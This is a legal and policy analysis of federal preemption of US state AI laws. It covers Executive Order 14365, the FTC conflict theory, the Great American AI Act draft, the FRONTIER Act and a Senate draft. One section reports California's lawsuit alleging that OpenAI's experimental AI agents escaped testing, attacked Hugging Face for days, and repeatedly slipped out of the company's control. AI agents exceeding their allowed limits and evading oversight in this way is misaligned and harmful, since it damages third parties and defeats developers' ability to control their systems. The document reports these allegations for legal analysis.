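Few people have asked Congress to exempt AI from negligence or discrimination law outright, and the closest requests concern developers' liability. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Lehane suggested in 2025 that companies volunteering their models for federal review might receive "liability protections including preemption". It was unclear whether he meant protection from private lawsuits or only from state regulation. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, was more explicit. Her RISE Act of 2025 would have shielded developers from some civil suits over errors their products made while professionals such as doctors were using them, provided the developers published technical information about the models.

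The White House made a broader request in March 2026. According to Just Security, the administration's framework for Congress would preserve generally applicable laws but stop states from penalising developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Suppose a developer ignores repeated warnings that criminals are using its model to defraud pensioners, and a criminal then defrauds more of them. If "penalising" includes awarding damages, these later victims could not sue the developer even under ordinary negligence law.

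Supporters of such a rule argue that a developer often can't see or control what others do with its model, especially once anyone can download it. That is a fair reason not to hold developers liable for every misuse. But negligence law already takes it into account, because liability depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable and whether the developer took reasonable care. A blanket rule would mainly help developers who could easily have prevented the harm and did not.

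The other candidate for preemption is disparate-impact liability. The employer with the interview software would face it whether or not it meant to screen out women. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to examine whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact rules, an order that covered far more than AI. If federal law were found to preempt those rules, the rejected women would lose their best claim, even under a federal AI statute that preserved state discrimination law.

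### Override only what Congress replaces

In The New York Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly. He instead proposed a federal rule requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and accepted that such a rule could supersede state laws. This would be ceiling preemption only on the subject Congress had regulated, so it would give no reason to override a state law on hiring software or deepfakes.

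People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk have good reason to consider this trade. A court challenge or lobbying in one legislature can defeat a state law, while a federal standard would bind every American developer and could draw on classified information that no state has. Lehane makes the same point about expertise. He wants federal law to require independent audits, incident reporting, strong security and whistleblower protections.

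How much would be lost by trading state laws for a federal standard depends on how strong that standard is. An article reposted by the AI safety group Encode (2026) describes the state laws OpenAI favours as generally more permissive than safety advocates would like, with "relatively few regulatory teeth". If Congress copied them into a federal ceiling, no state could later require more, even after an accident showed the standard was inadequate. A federal floor would let states require more, but companies would lose the uniformity that makes the trade attractive to them.

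Preemption may also benefit companies less than they suggest. Lehane reports that California, New York and Illinois have converged on similar frontier laws, and he urges other states to copy them, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism". If it works, the "patchwork" he warns about would largely disappear in frontier safety without preemption. His better argument is that other states don't have to follow the pattern.

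### Override nothing, or nothing without strong federal protections

State officials of both parties have opposed preemption more consistently than any other group. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium, which they said would endanger state laws including those on explicit AI-generated images, deceptive election deepfakes and algorithms that set rents. In June, 260 legislators from all 50 states sent a letter opposing it too, and 36 attorneys general wrote again in November, when Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. These letters are strong evidence that states would resist preemption with no federal replacement. They are weaker evidence of whether the signatories would give up a particular state law for a good federal one, since nobody offered them that exchange in 2025.

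Republican governors have opposed their own party's president over preemption. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led 17 of them in asking the Senate to remove the moratorium from a budget bill that they otherwise praised. Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech". Spencer Cox of Utah, who had signed a law regulating mental health chatbots, argued that states must be able to protect children while the country pursues leadership in AI. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the White House responded by putting direct political pressure on its Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

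Populist conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon distrust the technology companies and see preemption as a favour to them. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the House bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and later said she would have voted no if she had known. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media fear losing state rules on chatbots and social media. Leading Democrats, including Senators Cantwell and Edward Markey, share Hung's objection that Congress would be removing protections without replacing them. That objection would be much weaker if Congress passed a serious statute. Some Democrats are willing to negotiate, though. Lehane mentions a federal proposal by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the Republican Jay Obernolte.

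### Does discrimination law work without audits?

Civil-rights groups, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argue that exempting discrimination law from preemption is not enough, because the law is much harder to enforce if nobody can see what the software is doing. A woman rejected after the recorded video interview would know only that she did not get the job. To bring a disparate-impact claim, she must identify the practice that screened women out and show the disparity, which requires other applicants' scores. New York City's audit and notice requirements are supposed to provide some of this information.

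General law gives applicants some recourse. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday under ordinary federal discrimination statutes, without the help of an audit law, after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its screening tools. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 she let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. But Mobley knew whose software to suspect, partly because he had applied through Workday's own platform. Many applicants would not know this, and a lawyer will hesitate to take a case in which the evidence becomes available only after filing suit.

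So the civil-rights groups are right that secrecy weakens the statute, but it is less clear that existing AI-specific rules do much to reduce that secrecy. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's ordinance and reported in 2024 finding audit reports from only 18 and the required notices from 13. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the ordinance covered, but employers largely decide that for themselves, and outsiders cannot check.

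A state could also get the information without singling out AI, by requiring every large employer to report what share of men and women passes each stage of hiring, whether software or a manager makes the decision. Such a law would probably pass all three tests a court might use. It would cost employers more than an audit of one program and reveal less about why the software scores women lower, but it would give the rejected applicant much of what she needs. Losing AI-specific audits would still matter because they are more precise, but they aren't the only way to make discrimination law enforceable.

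### What California is attempting under general law

The clearest test of generally applicable state law so far began on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. In July, agents running on experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The state says OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

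The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community at large. Neither statute mentions AI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments that it did not maintain. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and withholding details of other incidents.

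Others have also used general law this way. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's trade practices act and common law, alleging, among other things, deceptive and unconscionable acts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Four days before California filed, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) invoked the same California statute against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined 15 states in demanding answers about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

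All this gives the industry some support. A state can plainly try to pursue an AI developer for unsafe testing without an AI statute, and can ask for a great deal. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state is seeking an injunction, repayment of profits, abatement of the nuisance and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if each of 80 losses of control counted as one, but about $44 million if each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the July attack did.

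But the suit also shows that general law can depend on other rules. A deception claim needs a promise to enforce, and California can point to the safety framework that OpenAI published voluntarily. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. Without such laws, a company could make itself harder to sue by promising less. The Unfair Competition Law also lets plaintiffs sue over "unlawful" practices, which include violations of other statutes such as SB 53. The part of a claim that rests on SB 53 would probably fail if Congress overrode that law.

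General law is also limited by timing, because a state relying on it may learn about a danger only from the victims. California sued four months after the attack, and says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public material. This doesn't prove that AI-specific laws work better, since SB 53 was in force in July and did not prevent the attack either.

A savings clause for general laws might not protect the whole suit. Penalties for misleading the public look safe, since any company can incur them. An injunction requiring OpenAI to monitor experimental models in a particular way would be more likely to be preempted. OpenAI could argue that California was using a general statute to impose an AI-specific rule, much as Texas tried to use one to regulate airline advertising in *Morales*.

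### What voters and election money show

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI rules, but the questions have been too broad to show which state laws people would keep. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not mention states, so someone who favours strict federal rules and no state AI laws could have given the same answer as someone who wants to keep state laws. A YouGov survey later that year for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption, asked about stopping states from regulating AI, and opponents outnumbered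 supporters by about three to one. Neither poll asked whether general laws should be exempt from preemption.

The 2026 midterms are not much more informative, despite the money involved. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit connected with Public First but barred the use of that money on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's network. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general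 election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Stan puts the spending at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him; Sledge counts $21.3 million in total. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a victory for preemption.

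Leading the Future then grew cautious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate contest, which she lost. Graham's opponent had attacked her as "Data Center Darline", a reference to local construction rather than state AI laws. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. Since that includes candidates Public First supported, their party probably mattered more to voters than their position on preemption.

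## Where have the executive order and the bills of 2026 drawn the line?

After the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, its supporters turned to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. On November 18, 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reported that Republicans were considering moratorium language for the defence bill. The attempt failed in early December, when House leaders decided to look for another bill to carry it.

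Representative Lori Trahan, who later co-wrote the main House bills, describes the executive order that followed as the White House's next move after the defence bill failed (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Her account simplifies the timing. IAPP reported that a draft of the order was already circulating in November, so the White House was pursuing both routes at once.

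### What the order could do without Congress

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, could not repeal any state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and the rules that agencies make under powers Congress has given them. An order that directs federal officials is not on that list, so it can override state law only if it leads to something that is, such as a new statute or agency rule.

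The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force may argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is unlawful for some other reason. A judge would still apply ordinary law to each argument.

The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of their federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The condition applied to "non-deployment" funds, the money a state has left after paying to build its networks. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a similar condition. That vote does not settle whether the administration may impose one, since Congress's refusal to pass a new rule is weak evidence of what an older statute allows. But an agency needs statutory authority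 to put conditions on a grant, and a state could reasonably argue that a broadband law gives no authority over AI policy. Even so, a state might drop a bill rather than fight over the money.

The executive order told White House officials to draft a preemption proposal for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. The exceptions do not include generally applicable laws, though an ordinary fraud statute is probably not the kind of "AI law" the order was meant to target.

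### What the White House asked Congress to pass

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its proposal, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast). Under the proposal, states would keep their traditional power to enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

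Other parts of the framework qualify that promise. The bar on penalising developers for other people's misuse of their models could block an ordinary negligence suit. Under another provision, states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. This version of the burden test compares AI with a human doing the same thing, and it is the version that the Illinois biometric privacy law would probably fail.

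The framework has no legal force, and not all Republicans agreed with it. Senator Blackburn produced her own draft bill that month. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* found that the framework and her draft were broadly similar in direction but took different approaches to liability and preemption, the parts that matter most for general laws.

### Colorado's act and the FTC's conflict theory

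The executive order singled out Colorado's AI Act of 2024 for criticism. The act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. The order said this requirement might force a model to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex. Colorado's legislature replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled, with SB 189, which is lighter and more favourable to business, according to Bullock. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado had already postponed the act once, in 2025, after businesses complained about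 it. The repeal therefore provides little evidence about whether the order works, and none about whether its legal theories are sound.

One of those theories returned in July in a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The order had told the FTC to explain when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The proposed statement treats laws like Colorado's original act as impliedly preempted. The reasoning behind the order is roughly that if state law makes a developer change a model's accurate answer, the changed answer deceives the user. On this reasoning, the developer cannot obey both the state law and the FTC Act, so the state law must yield.

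The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law in this way. EPIC's argument is stronger, because the FTC Act has no express preemption clause and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it for decades. A policy statement is also not a binding rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that its labelling rules overrode state injury suits, and since 2024 courts have owed agencies even less deference on the meaning of statutes.

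If a court did accept the theory, it could hardly limit it to AI-specific laws, because conflict preemption depends on what a state law requires, not on whether it mentions AI. An ordinary discrimination statute also pressures the employer with the video-interview software to change the software's scores, because women fall below the cut-off more often than men. If changing the scores is deception, that statute conflicts with the FTC Act just as Colorado's act supposedly did. Congress has not passed a savings clause to prevent this result, and under *Geier* even a savings clause may not be enough.

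The facts only weakly support the alleged conflict, though. The employer can obey both laws without falsifying anything, either by dropping the software or by lowering the cut-off for everyone. A developer could also adjust its scoring and tell its customers about the change. A hiring score usually predicts how well someone will do the job, so removing an irrelevant facial measurement may make it more accurate.

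### The Great American AI Act draft

The first detailed bipartisan text came from the House. Bullock reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their draft on June 4. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in return for preemption, including requirements that developers of the most powerful models publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

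Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Development" covers what a developer does before releasing a model: setting its training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The section exempts laws "of general applicability" and any remedy under the common law, with no condition about the burdens they impose. It also exempts laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, including the use of any product built on a model, and the powers that the bill itself gives to state officials.

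New York City's hiring ordinance, Local Law 144, names AI and would probably fail every test for a generally applicable law. But this draft distinguishes between developing AI and using it, and its saving for use should protect the ordinance, which governs employers that use a hiring tool. The discrimination statute and the biometric law should survive too, as general laws. An AI-specific law can therefore survive under this draft without anyone deciding what "generally applicable" means.

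The ban was much wider than the federal rules that would replace state law. It covered the development of "any" model, while the draft's safety duties applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest systems pass. A state could not have written special rules for how a small company trains a hiring model, even though the draft's safety duties would not have covered that company.

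The number of state laws the draft would preempt is disputed. On the narrowest reading, it would preempt only the state laws on frontier safety: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual independent audits. Bullock thinks that would have been a fair exchange for the federal rules, but he doubts that a court would read the text so narrowly. On his functional reading, the draft would also preempt a law that nominally regulates deployment if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

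He lists several laws that he thinks would almost certainly fall:

- a Texas law that, among other things, forbids anyone to develop an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material
- California's AB 2013, which makes developers disclose information about their training data
- Colorado's SB 189
- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions

He is less sure about state child-safety laws on chatbots, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws regulate the companies that operate chatbots, but an operator might have to retrain the model to comply.

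The narrowest reading is hard to defend, because the ban covered the development of "any" model, not just the most powerful ones. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* goes further and reports that the draft would not override even Illinois's SB 315, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on state laws about how developers decide whether a model is safe to release. The Texas prohibition would be at risk of preemption even under a facial test, since it names developing a system.

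Bullock's argument is weaker for the chatbot laws. He relies on cases such as *National Meat*, where the Court refused to let California regulate slaughterhouses through a ban on sales. The statute in that case had no clause preserving state rules on sales, whereas this draft expressly preserves rules on the "offering, or use" of AI products. Many rules on what a chatbot may tell a child will require some retraining, and if that were enough to override them, the clause would protect very little. A court could leave Idaho's law in force and still strike down a law that banned the sale of any model not trained in a prescribed way, which is the kind of evasion the Court rejected in *National Meat*. Colorado's law and California's privacy rules might survive in part, since a court could separate duties on companies using the software from duties on those training it.

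Bullock's larger objection is that the draft would have prevented the stronger laws he expects states to pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI's risks grow. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause considerably before introducing the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. The section preserves generally applicable laws, rules on deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and states'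 own purchasing and use of AI. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | Overridden | Overridden |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | Probably overridden | Probably survives |
| Texas ban on developing systems to produce child abuse material | Probably overridden | Survives |
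| Idaho's chatbot law | Disputed | Survives |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Probably survives | Survives |
| Discrimination and negligence law | Survives | Survives |

This is close to the exchange Bullock asked for. Because the clause lists subjects, far less depends on the meaning of "generally applicable". A law on hiring software or deepfakes falls outside the three areas whether or not it names AI.

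The word "new" would still cause trouble, because it could mean obligations beyond those in the federal act or obligations that a state adopts after it. On the second reading, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, although the sponsors plainly intended to displace it. A sponsor's summary might help persuade a judge, but it does not bind the court. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger AI rules, still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the preemption of state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

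### Where the House bills override general law

Both House texts openly override ordinary negligence law for one group, the independent organisations that would assess developers' safety practices. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) makes a licensed assessor immune "under Federal and State law" from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is a federal suit for death or serious physical injury, in which the victim must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The June draft had almost the same provision.

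Suppose an assessor carelessly approves a developer's safeguards, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that destroys a billion dollars of property but injures nobody. The victims could still sue the developer, but they could not sue the assessor, even if it had deliberately ignored the danger. The argument for immunity is that few firms would assess these models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But Bullock points out that under the Illinois law, where developers pay their own auditors, the risk of a later lawsuit is one of the few things that discourage rubber-stamping. The federal bill would instead rely on licensing and conflict-of-interest rules, and an assessor's caution would depend on how well the Commerce Department enforced them.

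Conflict preemption might also give developers some protection. The saving clause in the June draft began "Nothing in this section", so it limited the express preemption clause but not the sections on safety and audits. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Commerce Department suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the kind of injunction California is seeking under general law would interfere with a federal decision to let the work continue. The argument would be strongest if the department had examined the same danger and deliberately chosen a milder remedy, as the Transportation Department did with airbags in *Geier*. If the department had done nothing, a court would have little basis for finding a conflict.

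### Trahan's revision

On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision changes Section 9 to "floor preemption", so state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. In her December article, Trahan adds that assessors would work inside the largest AI companies, developers would have to report near misses, and the government could order specific corrections. She had not yet released the bill's text.

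A federal floor would protect general state laws more than its subject suggests. A developer can usually obey both a federal minimum and a stricter state rule, and even the majority in *Geier* accepted that state suits may require more than a minimum standard. A developer sued for negligence over poor testing would therefore have a weaker conflict defence than under the July bill.

Courts would instead have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A state's one-day deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than a federal three-day deadline, but a state requirement to report different information in a different format may only add paperwork. Federal medical privacy law already preserves state rules that are "more stringent", so judges would have some experience to draw on. Broadband Breakfast asks whether a federal floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of state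 laws they have now.

### The Senate draft and the next Congress

The Senate's negotiators have disclosed much less. Majority Leader John Thune has been working with Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill for the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the September draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

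The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, and the report does not specify which laws it would override or whether it would exempt general ones. An exemption would matter more here than in the House bills, because a federal duty of care overlaps heavily with state negligence law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's negligence claims, because the statute overrode differing state "requirements" and the Court counted common-law duties among them. If the Senate used similar wording and included no savings clause, a developer with federal permission to release a model could argue that no jury may find the release negligent.

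None of these bills was close to passing in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats would likely hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, and that this made strong AI legislation much more likely.

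Even with those numbers, Democrats would be four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 more senators and 29 more representatives if every member voted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards a lighter bill. The president would have to sign Trahan's floor, but in his own framework he asks Congress to keep states out of AI development altogether.
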